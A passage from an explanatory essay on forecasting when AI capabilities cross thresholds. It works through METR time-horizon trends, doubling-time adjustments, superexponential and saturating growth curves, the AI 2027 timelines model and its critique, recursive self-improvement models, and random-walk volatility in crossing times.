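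According to the METR employee, the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate. If a suite has ten tasks for each doubling of length, and each year's best model solves 30 more of them than the last, starting with the shortest, the horizon doubles three times a year. METR chose the spread of tasks, but the steady rise in scores is a finding. If models had stopped improving for a year, the line would have gone flat. Fithian adds that the calculation of each horizon doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the points onto a line over time.

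Another commenter on the post questioned what the exponential means. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. When these scores are converted to time horizons, the small gains give Claude Opus 4.5 double the horizon of GPT-5 and triple that of o3. The commenter accepted that METR had done real empirical work to justify the conversion, but doubted that Claude Opus 4.5 was three times as capable as o3 in any ordinary sense. Many other benchmarks might also show exponential growth if someone measured how long their tasks take people.

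The formula for a threshold forecast needs a scale on which growth is steady and on which the forecaster can place the threshold, but it doesn't need a definition of "three times as capable." Fithian's reanalysis suggests that the logarithm of METR's horizon meets the first requirement, because the ability scores it gives the models almost coincide with those logarithms after rescaling. Placing the threshold, however, depends on difficulty continuing to rise with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. If difficulty rises more steeply there, steady gains in ability will produce slower growth in the horizon, and the forecast date will be too early.

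The choice of tasks is a more serious problem than the choice of curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They attributed at least part of the difference to the benchmark's human times, which were annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who knew the code would need. When METR hired people to attempt four fixes rated at under 15 minutes, the attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the times for easy tasks shortens the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the trend line steeper. In the common example, the far crossing is 2.7 years away with a doubling time of 70 days and 5.5 years away with one of 143 days.

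AI may also improve faster on tasks that a computer can score than on real work, as Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the tidier and the messier tasks. However, none of their tasks scored above 8 out of 16, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their result is evidence against slower progress on moderately messy work, but progress could still be slower on the messiest work.

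### Three kinds of adjustment

After choosing a baseline rate, a modeller usually adjusts it for each scenario. "Progress is 20% slower" can mean multiplying the growth rate, multiplying the doubling time, or leaving both unchanged and adding a fixed delay. The table shows the results for the common example, in months.

| Adjustment | Doubling time | Near threshold | Far threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
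| None | 4.0 | 13.5 | 55.7 |
| Growth rate × 0.8 | 5.0 | 16.9 | 69.7 |
| Doubling time × 1.2 | 4.8 | 16.2 | 66.9 |
| Fixed delay of 6 months | 4.0 | 19.5 | 61.7 |
| Growth rate × 0.5 | 8.0 | 27.1 | 111.5 |
| Growth rate × 2 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 27.9 |

A 20% lower growth rate makes the doubling time 25% longer, but a 20% longer doubling time makes the growth rate only 17% lower, since 1/1.2 is 0.83. METR's announcement mixes up the two measures when it describes the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as progress being "20% more rapid". That change makes the doubling time 21% shorter and the growth rate 26% higher.

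An adjustment to the growth rate has to apply to the number of doublings per year, not to the annual multiple. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows eightfold each year. Multiplying the number of doublings by 0.8 lengthens the doubling time to five months. Multiplying the eight by 0.8 instead gives 6.4-fold growth, which corresponds to a doubling time of only about four and a half months.

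A fixed delay, which adds the same number of months at every threshold, is suitable for an interruption such as a six-month halt to training after which growth resumes at its old pace. A growth rate of 0.8 times the baseline adds one month per doubling, so it causes less delay than the halt if the threshold is under six doublings away and more if it is further. A temporary slowdown also works like a fixed delay if it ends before the threshold is crossed. For example, a year at half speed loses one and a half doublings, which is a delay of six months.

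Lowering the growth rate also delays the crossing more than raising it by the same factor brings it forward. At the far threshold, where the original wait is 55.7 months, halving the rate adds another 55.7 months, while doubling it shortens the wait by 27.9. No increase in the rate can shorten the wait by more than 55.7 months, but the delay grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

The result therefore depends on which quantity a modeller varies. Suppose she considers 0.5 to 1.5 times the baseline plausible. If she applies that range to the growth rate, the far crossing falls between 37 and 111 months. If she applies it to the doubling time, the crossing falls between 28 and 84 months. Both inputs vary by "plus or minus 50%", but varying the growth rate produces a much longer tail of late dates. Expressing the range as factors avoids this problem because "half to double" describes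 the same range for either quantity.

### Counting the same speed-up twice

An adjustment can also count an effect that the baseline growth rate already includes. AI systems now help build their successors, and many modellers expect this to speed up progress. But if researchers were already using AI tools during the years used to fit the trend, the fitted growth rate includes part of that speed-up. Multiplying that rate by the full speed-up counts that part twice.

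If AI tools sped up progress by an average factor of 1.5 during the years used for the fit, and the modeller expects a factor of 2 in future, both compared with research without AI, the correct multiplier is 2/1.5, or 1.33. In the common example, this shortens the doubling time from four months to three and puts the far crossing at 41.8 months. Multiplying by two instead counts the baseline speedup twice and gives 27.9 months, which is 14 months too early. The error is small if AI tools contributed little during the baseline years, so an older baseline carries less risk of double counting, though it may be out of date in other ways.

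A forecaster needs to know what period a published speed-up is measured against. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. A forecaster could apply that factor to a trend fitted to that period, but not to one that includes the faster models of 2026.

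Double counting can also make a forecast too late. If a line fitted to recent data already reflects a slowdown, lowering its slope for the same cause delays the crossing a second time.

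## Growth that speeds up or levels off

The dates so far are based on a constant doubling time from now until the crossing. If the doubling time shortens or lengthens along the way, the date can move by years, and inputs that had a large effect on it may have almost none.

Forecasters use four main shapes of growth:

- **Exponential:** every doubling takes the same time, so the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
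- **Superexponential:** each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the line bends upward.
- **Subexponential:** each doubling takes more time than the one before, but growth has no ceiling.
- **Saturating:** growth looks exponential at first, then slows and approaches a ceiling. The usual choice is a logistic or S-shaped curve, which is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

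With a saturating curve, the date depends on the ceiling. Suppose the horizon in the common example follows a logistic curve that initially doubles about every four months. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it crosses the near threshold of 167 hours after 14.5 months, only a month later than under exponential growth. With a ceiling of 200 hours it takes 23.5 months, and with a ceiling of 160 hours it never reaches the threshold.

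### When each doubling takes less time

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The second takes 4.05 months, the fourteenth a little over one month, and the thirtieth about six days. Write *D* for the first doubling time and *r* for the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, here 0.9. The time *T* for *n* doublings is

T = D + Dr + Dr² + … + Dr^(n−1)

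Multiplying both sides by *r* and subtracting the result from the first line cancels every term except the first and the last:

T × (1 − r) = D × (1 − r^n)

T = D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As *n* grows, r^n shrinks towards zero and *T* approaches D / (1 − r), which is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. The table gives times in months for a first doubling of 4.5 months.

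| Each doubling takes | 14 doublings | 30 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | 125.9 | 740.2 | never |
| the same time | 63.0 | 135.0 | never |
| 5% less time | 46.1 | 70.7 | 90.0 |
| 10% less time | 34.7 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| 15% less time | 26.9 | 29.8 | 30.0 |

In the 10% row, going from 14 doublings to 30 raises the threshold about 65,000-fold but delays the crossing by only 8.4 months, compared with 72 months under exponential growth. The starting level matters just as little, because the measure crosses the threshold within 45 months however far below it starts.

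The date therefore depends almost entirely on *D* and *r*. Doubling the first doubling time doubles every number in the table. Changing the shrink factor from 10% to 5% moves the limit from 45 months to 90. It is hard to think of a measurement that could distinguish those two values today.

In the common example, accelerating growth also brings the two threshold crossings closer together. If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, growth reaches the lower threshold after 12.0 months and the higher one after 30.8. With a constant four-month doubling time, it reaches them after 13.5 and 55.7 months.

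### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known forecast to use this curve is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by members of the AI Futures Project about the arrival of superhuman AI. It estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI agents that each code 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, with 5% of the company's computing budget enough to run 30 agents for every research engineer.

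They used two methods. The simpler one extended METR's time-horizon trend, and each run of its simulation went roughly like this:

1. Start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This value was the same in every run.
2. Draw the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central value was 10 working years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
3. Draw a present doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months and an 80% range from 2.5 to 9.
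4. Choose a shape. Lifland made 45% of runs superexponential, 45% exponential and 10% subexponential. Jurkovic's shares were 40%, 50% and 10%. Each doubling took 10% less time than the last in a superexponential run, and 10% more in a subexponential one.
5. Add time to make the coder fast and cheap enough, typically four months, and subtract about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released.
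6. Shorten the result to allow for AI tools speeding up research along the way.

Both forecasters got a median of 2027. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039, and Jurkovic's from 2025 to 2033.

Jurkovic's and Lifland's central thresholds for a superhuman coder differ by a factor of 80. Under exponential growth at their central doubling time, the higher threshold takes 28 months longer to reach. On the superexponential curve, Jurkovic's threshold takes 29 months to reach and Lifland's takes 37, before the adjustments in the last two steps. So in the runs that contributed most to the early dates, a large disagreement about what a superhuman coder requires changed the resulting date by less than eight months.

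### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym posted a long critique of the model and its code. The main target was the superexponential curve, which reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date. With the central values, the horizon after *t* months is

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the term in brackets is zero and the horizon is infinite. For any later date the formula raises a negative number to a fractional power, so it gives no meaningful horizon for 2030.

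Another critic had already tested this by rerunning the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. No AI with such a short horizon could do anything useful, yet the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The finite sum explains both results. Lowering the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. With Lifland's central threshold, this moves the superexponential crossing from 37 months to 45 and the exponential crossing from 73 months to 234. The peak stayed in place because the superexponential runs moved little, while the much longer delay in the exponential runs made the median later.

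The forecasters first defended the results by pointing out that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different, but then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably from such a low start. They also argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling time too. If doublings get easier as horizons grow, a system with a much shorter horizon is at an earlier, slower part of the same curve. By that logic, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

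That answers the nanosecond test but doesn't address ordinary measurement error. If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, correcting them would leave the measured doubling time at 4.5 months and delay the superexponential crossing by only 2.4 months, compared with 15 months under exponential growth. If the AI systems really were at an earlier point on the curve, as in the reply, a tenfold lower start would delay the crossing by 19 months. So for the kind of error that forecasters worry about, the critics were right that the model barely responds to the starting level.

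#### Whether longer doublings are easier

The forecasters argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Long projects repeatedly use the same abilities, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so a system that has them can apply them to projects of any length. The physicist doubted this, particularly for language models, which learn from examples. Tutorials for short tasks are plentiful, but a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience.

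Neither side has data on this, since METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. Within that range, Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly linear rise in difficulty, which gives no sign that doublings get steadily easier. The exception is a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which may have made growth look superexponential for a while, because horizons rise quickly as models pass through it and more slowly afterwards.

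The forecasters' intuition was that the effect would become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. They acknowledged that, by that standard, their curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. By their reasoning, a 10% reduction that begins with the first doubling after 15 minutes is hard to justify.

#### Whether horizons must become infinite

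A second argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI better than people at coding projects of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives on a finite date, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. This is a good argument if the premise holds, but it doesn't show when the faster growth begins. Growth could stay exponential for years and exceed that only near the date the AI arrives.

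The physicist found the end of the curve implausible because, with the central values, the horizon rises from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, which is hardly enough time for a company to train a new model. But a small change in ability can produce a huge change in horizon, which weakens the objection. If a system succeeds on 49% of even the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is finite, and an improvement of two percentage points makes it infinite. The objection does show that "ten times the horizon" stops being a useful description of progress at that point.

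#### Whether the speed-up had already begun

Lifland and Jurkovic also pointed to METR's shorter doubling time for 2024 and 2025. The physicist replied that this could be a temporary burst or a shift to a faster but steady rate, and the forecasters later agreed that it was not strong evidence.

The model may also have counted the effect of AI tools on research twice. It sped up research in every run, including the ones labelled exponential, to represent help from AI. If AI tools had caused the recent acceleration, then using that acceleration to justify a superexponential curve would count their effect a second time. Both effects can be real, as the forecasters maintained, but the same few data points cannot serve as separate evidence for each.

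This part of the code also contained an error. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to raise the *extra* speed from AI gradually, so that a multiplier starting at 1.1 and ending at 8.5 would be 1.87 halfway, but the code gave 3.06. The physicist had noticed a symptom of this error when the model was run backwards to 2022. It showed research going at about 0.6 times its normal speed, as though early AI tools had slowed researchers down. Correcting the error made the median forecast about nine months later.

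#### Whether the shrink factor is 10%

The original model set the factor at 10% in every superexponential run, with little explanation. When Lifland added uncertainty about the factor in May 2025, his median moved by only one month, because a spread around 10% makes some runs earlier and others later, and these shifts largely cancel out in the median. Changing the central value has a larger effect. With Lifland's threshold, the crossing comes after 28 months at 15% and 51 months at 5%.

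After the dispute, the forecasters said they should have given superexponential growth a probability of *more* than 45%, even though their corrections made the forecast later. The May update alone moved this method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. They have a reasonable case that growth will eventually become superexponential. But the early dates also required that it had already begun and would continue, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the last, and the forecasters had very little evidence for that.

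### What the data can decide

The physicist also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched the past points almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

A more formal test came in 2026 from the Bayesian reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which fitted four curves to the ability scores it had estimated for each model. Ability on its scale corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth. The quadratic and power-law curves turned out superexponential, and the fourth was an S-curve with a ceiling. The reanalysis scored each curve on how well it predicted results left out of the fit. The scores were too close to pick a winner, but the forecasts were years apart:

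| Growth curve | One month: mean | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: mean | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

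For a 125-year horizon, the exponential curve's mean date lies outside the quadratic curve's 95% interval, and the quadratic mean lies well outside the exponential interval. Each interval measures the uncertainty in the date only if that curve's shape is right, so a forecaster who reports just one leaves out most of the uncertainty. Even if the shape is right, the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human task times as exact.

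The reanalysis also tried a fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Fitting the curve hardly changed the analyst's initial assumption about that date, because the data contained almost no information about it.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the analysis used only recent models, and that most of the curves would probably fit the trend since 2019 badly. He expected an exponential or a slightly superexponential power law to do best. The analyst then added the older models, but the scores moved even closer together.

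In the common example it is easy to see why a few years of data cannot settle the matter. These are the horizons in hours, starting from 16 with a first doubling of four months:

| Months from start | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 128 | 167 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 6,600 |
| 30 | 2,900 | 146,000 |

After a year, the curves differ by a factor of 1.3, far less than the uncertainty in a single METR estimate. By the time they differ by a factor of six, both are far above the length of any task METR has timed.

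However, data can rule out some ceilings. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes two months later, so the fitted ceiling must have been below about five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was at least 16 hours, and even the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours.

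Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm, which helps to explain the miss. An error of 20 minutes then counts the same whether the true value is two minutes or two hours, so the last few models determine almost the whole curve. Ge and colleagues did say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

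Their second model treats the horizon as a product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step, which took off with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 and June 2026. A product of several S-curves with staggered starts can look exponential for a long time, because each new curve rises as the previous one levels off, but it flattens after the last one. If AI progress works this way, a straight line on METR's chart depends on breakthroughs having arrived on time, and extending it assumes that more will follow.

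### Feedback against rising difficulty

If the data cannot show whether growth will speed up or level off, forecasters have to rely on what they believe drives progress. The main reason to expect acceleration is that AI systems can do some of the research that produces their successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

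*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that feedback alone does not guarantee accelerating progress, since most technologies contribute to their own improvement. It sets a stricter condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", which is met when AI is enough to keep progress speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This condition may not be met if ideas get harder to find or if a step that AI cannot speed up holds back the rest.

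Outside inputs matter because they have grown quickly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizon growth is proportional to growth in computing power. It estimates the ratio from OpenAI's past models and applies it to the company's own projections of its spending on computing up to 2030. When computing grows more slowly, so does the horizon, and later milestones are delayed the most. If the growth rate of computing halves after two years in the common example, each doubling takes eight months from then on. The near crossing has already happened by then, but the far one moves from 55.7 months to about 87.

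Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts feedback and rising difficulty into one model. Capability, *x*, is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current research approach. Progress follows

rate of progress = base rate × (1 − x)² × feedback

The middle factor represents rising difficulty. At *x* = 0.5 the same effort produces a quarter of the progress it produces today, and at 0.8 it produces 4%. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of work, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), a much higher level, at 0.8. With no feedback, the time to reach level *x* is

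crossing time = x / (base rate × (1 − x))

He sets the base rate at 1/24 per year so that AGI arrives around 2050, in line with expert surveys. ASI then takes 96 years. If research did not get harder, AGI would take 12 years and ASI 19 at the same base rate, so rising difficulty doubles the time to AGI and multiplies the time to ASI by five.

Feedback works against this. Whether it wins depends on a ratio, R:

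R = (gain × share passed on) / hardening

The gain is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. Some of the gain is lost in testing, approval and deployment, and the share passed on is the part that reaches the next generation of systems. Hardening is the rate at which research becomes less productive as capability rises. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1. In the scenarios below, only the gain changes, and an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research.

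| Scenario | Gain | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback can bring ASI sooner even when it never becomes self-amplifying. In the smooth-scaling scenario, R stays below 1 throughout, yet ASI arrives 22 years sooner. In the weak scenario, R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below it at a capability of about 0.3, well short of AGI, but the system keeps the lead it has gained by then.

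The strongest feedback brings the two thresholds within six months of each other, much as the shrinking doublings did. But nothing becomes infinite in Burtsev's model, because hardening grows without limit as *x* approaches 1 and R eventually falls below 1 however large the gain. A new research approach could raise the limit and start another burst, producing something like the staggered S-curves of Ge and colleagues.

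Physical limits can also hold capability back. In Burtsev's weak scenario, the delay depends on how much computing power is available when software is ready for AGI. With eight times what AGI requires, hardware causes no delay. With twice the requirement, it delays only ASI, and with three quarters, it delays both AGI and ASI. These cases assume that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, a figure chosen for illustration.

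Burtsev presents all these dates as consequences of assumptions, not as forecasts, and nobody has measured the gain or the hardening rate. Researchers cannot infer either one from a steep capability trend. More money and researchers raise the base rate, which speeds up progress without changing R, while a system that has just passed R = 1 may speed up too gradually for anyone to notice. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI adds to the productivity of the work on the next one, and how much harder that work has become.

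## Random variation and uncertainty about the growth rate

Even if AI progress is exponential on average, it will vary from year to year. Some years bring two breakthroughs and others none. Volatility is the size of these random variations around the average. Rate uncertainty is the forecaster's uncertainty about the average growth rate itself. Both widen the range of dates at which simulated progress crosses a given threshold. Random variations partly cancel over time, but the error from a growth rate set 10% too high accumulates each year.

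### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Applied to AI capability, the model is

log₂(next year's level) = log₂(this year's level) + m + s × shock

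where *m* is the drift in doublings a year, *s* is the volatility, and the shock comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the common example, *m* is 3. With *s* = 1, the horizon doubles between two and four times in about two thirds of years, so it grows 4- to 16-fold. With *s* = 2, the range is one to five doublings, and in about one year in 15 the horizon ends lower than it began. That is hard to believe of the best available AI system, so *s* = 2 is best read as an extreme case.

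In a random walk, shocks accumulate. After a bad year, the next year starts from the lower level, and the path does not tend to return to its old trend line. Forecast errors therefore grow with time even if the forecaster knows *m* and *s* exactly. A modeller who fits a straight line to the data treats each deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond compared the two methods by forecasting past costs of technologies such as solar panels from the data available at the time. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods, but AI capability may behave differently.

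If the drift is positive and the walk moves continuously, the crossing time follows a known distribution, the inverse Gaussian. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, describe its use for the length of strikes: the gap between management and workers wanders towards zero, and the strike ends when it gets there. For a threshold at distance *d*, the chance of having crossed by time *t* is

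P(crossed by t) = Φ((mt − d) / (s√t)) + e^(2md/s²) × Φ(−(mt + d) / (s√t))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *x*. The mean and variance are much simpler:

mean = d / m

variance = d × s² / m³

The volatility does not appear in the mean. For the near threshold, 3.4 doublings at three a year take 1.13 years on average, or 13.5 months, whatever *s* is. The rest of the distribution does change. These are the crossing times in months for the near threshold:

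| Volatility (*s*) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 19.2 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 24.4 | 13.5 |

More volatility brings the median forward while stretching the late tail, and the two effects balance in the mean.

Forecasters cannot estimate the volatility *s* from crossing times alone, because doubling *d*, *m* and *s* together leaves the distribution of those times unchanged. For the same reason, medical statisticians who use this model for declining health often set the variance to 1, as *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) explains. Forecasters have to estimate *s* from the capability measurements.

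### Why the first crossing tends to come early

Smooth growth reaches the near threshold after 13.5 months. On the random walk, exactly half the paths are above the threshold at that time. Another 6% of paths with *s* = 1, and 12% with *s* = 2, have crossed it and fallen back below. The second term in the formula is this share. A crossing counts even if the path later drops, so 56% or 62% of the paths have crossed by then, and the median crossing time is earlier than 13.5 months.

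This head start barely depends on how far away the threshold is. For distant thresholds it approaches s²/(2m²) years, which is 0.7 months with *s* = 1 and 2.7 months with *s* = 2. At the far threshold, the higher volatility shortens the median time only from 55.7 months to 53.2.

Counting the first crossing makes sense if the ups and downs are real. Once a company has a system that can do a month of skilled work, it still has that system even if the next year's release is worse. The best level so far is the running maximum of the walk, and *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out that the running maximum reaches a threshold exactly when the walk first does.

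Stopping a simulation at the first reading above the threshold makes much less sense if the ups and downs are measurement errors, because a lucky test result then counts as a new ability. The more often the simulation takes a reading, the sooner this tends to happen. This is a risk with time horizons, since METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings. A modeller who treats all the scatter around METR's trend line as volatility will probably set *s* too high and get a median that is too early.

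### When average growth is zero or negative

If the drift is zero, every path still crosses the threshold eventually. The median wait is finite, but some waits are so long that the mean is infinite. For the near threshold with *s* = 1, half the paths cross within about 25 years.

If the drift is negative, some paths never cross. Lee and Whitmore give the chance that a path ever does, which in the notation used here is

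P(ever crosses) = e^(−2|m|d/s²)

If the horizon shrinks by a tenth of a doubling a year on average and *s* = 1, the chance of ever crossing is 51% for the near threshold and 6% for the far one. Distance therefore affects whether the crossing happens at all, whereas with positive average growth it affects only the date.

### Which average stays fixed

The simulation loop described at the start multiplies the horizon each month by a growth factor and then by a random factor close to 1. A modeller must decide what "close to 1" means. The factors 1.25 and 0.75 average exactly 1, but a month of each leaves the horizon 6% lower than growth alone would, because 1.25 × 0.75 is 0.94. The factors 1.25 and 0.8 have no net effect because their product is 1, although their average is slightly higher than 1.

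If the modeller chooses random factors that average 1, she fixes the average growth of the *level*, and the typical path then grows more slowly than she intended:

typical growth = m − 0.35 × s²

where *m* is now the growth of the average level, in doublings a year, and 0.35 is half the natural logarithm of 2. If she chooses factors whose *logarithms* average zero, typical growth stays at *m*.

*MRI turbulence and thermal instability in accretion disks* (Ross, Latter and Tehranchi, 2017) uses the same mathematics to study hot gas around black holes. In its model, the temperature would grow exponentially without turbulence, but turbulence keeps disturbing that growth. The average temperature over all paths still follows the exponential curve, however strong the turbulence is. Most individual paths fall below that curve, and a few extremely hot ones raise the average.

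The choice reverses the effect of volatility on the median. These are median crossing times in months for the near threshold, with average growth set at three doublings a year in both columns:

| Volatility (*s*) | Average growth of the logarithm fixed | Average growth of the level fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 18.6 |

Two modellers could both report "three doublings a year with a volatility of 2" but get medians seven months apart and disagree about whether volatility hastens or delays AI.

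If the average growth of the level is held fixed, the typical path stops growing once *s* exceeds about 2.9. Ross and colleagues regard this kind of result as an artefact of the mathematics, since adding more noise to an unstable system should not stabilise it. Fixing the average growth of the level is standard in finance, where the average return on an asset is a natural quantity to fix, and AI researchers have adopted the convention from there. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the economic value of AGI this way, though none of its conclusions depend on that choice.

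For time-horizon forecasts, the modeller should fix the average growth of the logarithm of the time horizon. Published doubling times come from straight lines fitted to that logarithm, so they already describe the typical path. Treating a published doubling time as the average growth of the horizon itself subtracts the volatility correction from a rate that doesn't include it.

### When the growth rate itself is uncertain

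To represent uncertainty about the growth rate, a modeller draws the rate once at the start of each run and keeps it fixed. Suppose the rate is typically three doublings a year with a 30% spread, meaning that its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3. About two thirds of runs then have between 2.2 and 4.0 doublings a year. METR's doubling times for the periods since 2019, 2023 and 2024 span a similar range, corresponding to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year.

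With the rate fixed within a run, the crossing time is simply *d* divided by that run's rate. A threshold four times as far away therefore has four times the spread in months. Independent shocks cancel more as time goes on, so at four times the distance their spread only doubles. If *c* is the spread in the rate, the standard deviations of the crossing time are

from the rate ≈ c × d / m

from the shocks = s × √d / m^1.5

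They are equal when

d = s² / (m × c²)

With *s* = 1, *m* = 3 and *c* = 0.3, this gives 1 / (3 × 0.09), or about 3.7 doublings. The near threshold is slightly closer than that, and the far threshold is almost four times as far. The table shows the 10th-to-90th percentile range in months.

| What varies | Near threshold | Far threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks only (*s* = 1) | 8.7 to 19.2 | 45 to 67 |
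| Rate only (30% spread) | 9.2 to 19.9 | 38 to 82 |
| Both | 7.6 to 22.5 | 36 to 85 |

A model with only independent shocks does reasonably well at the near threshold. At the far threshold, its interval is less than half as wide as it should be, and it gives a 0.3% chance of a crossing later than seven years, compared with about 10% when the growth rate is also uncertain. It also wrongly implies that the far date is easier to predict relative to the wait, because the standard deviation from shocks alone falls from 31% of the average wait at the near threshold to 15% at the far one. The standard deviation from rate uncertainty stays at about 30% of the wait at any distance.

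The comparison depends on the volatility. With *s* = 2, the two sources of uncertainty become equal at 14.8 doublings, so shocks would matter about as much as uncertainty about the rate even at the far threshold. Shocks may also persist from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond found signs of this in their cost data and extended their model to allow for it. If fast years tend to follow fast years, the shocks cancel less and behave more like an error in the rate.

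Volatility causes some of the uncertainty about the growth rate. Estimating the drift of a random walk from *n* years of data gives a standard error of s/√n. With *s* = 1 and three years of data, that is 0.58 doublings a year, or 19% of a rate of three. When forecasting three years ahead, this error adds as much uncertainty about the capability level as future shocks do, and at longer horizons it adds more. Farmer and Lafond note that a classical method for calculating forecast intervals leaves out this kind of error.

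The past rate may also stop applying, for instance because investment slows. Better measurements of past models would not remove that uncertainty.

The shape of the spread also affects the mean. If the rate is as likely to be 1.35 times its central value as to be that value divided by 1.35, early and late crossings are equally common, and the median stays at 13.5 months for the near threshold and 55.7 for the far one. But a slow run adds more months than a fast run saves, so the 30% spread raises the means by about 5%, to 14.2 and 58.3 months.

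Drawing the rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.9 changes the mean wait more drastically. A very small share of runs then have a rate barely above zero, and they take so long that the mean wait is infinite even among the runs that do cross. The median is still 13.5 months. A simulation of a few thousand runs would produce a finite mean, but it would depend mostly on the slowest run.

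### Randomness with feedback

Growth that feeds on itself can reach infinity on a finite date, as in the previous section, where each doubling took less time than the last. Predictions of such dates have a poor record. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Two studies add randomness to models in which AI improves AI, and they reach opposite conclusions about whether randomness can prevent the explosion.

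#### Shocks that can lower capability

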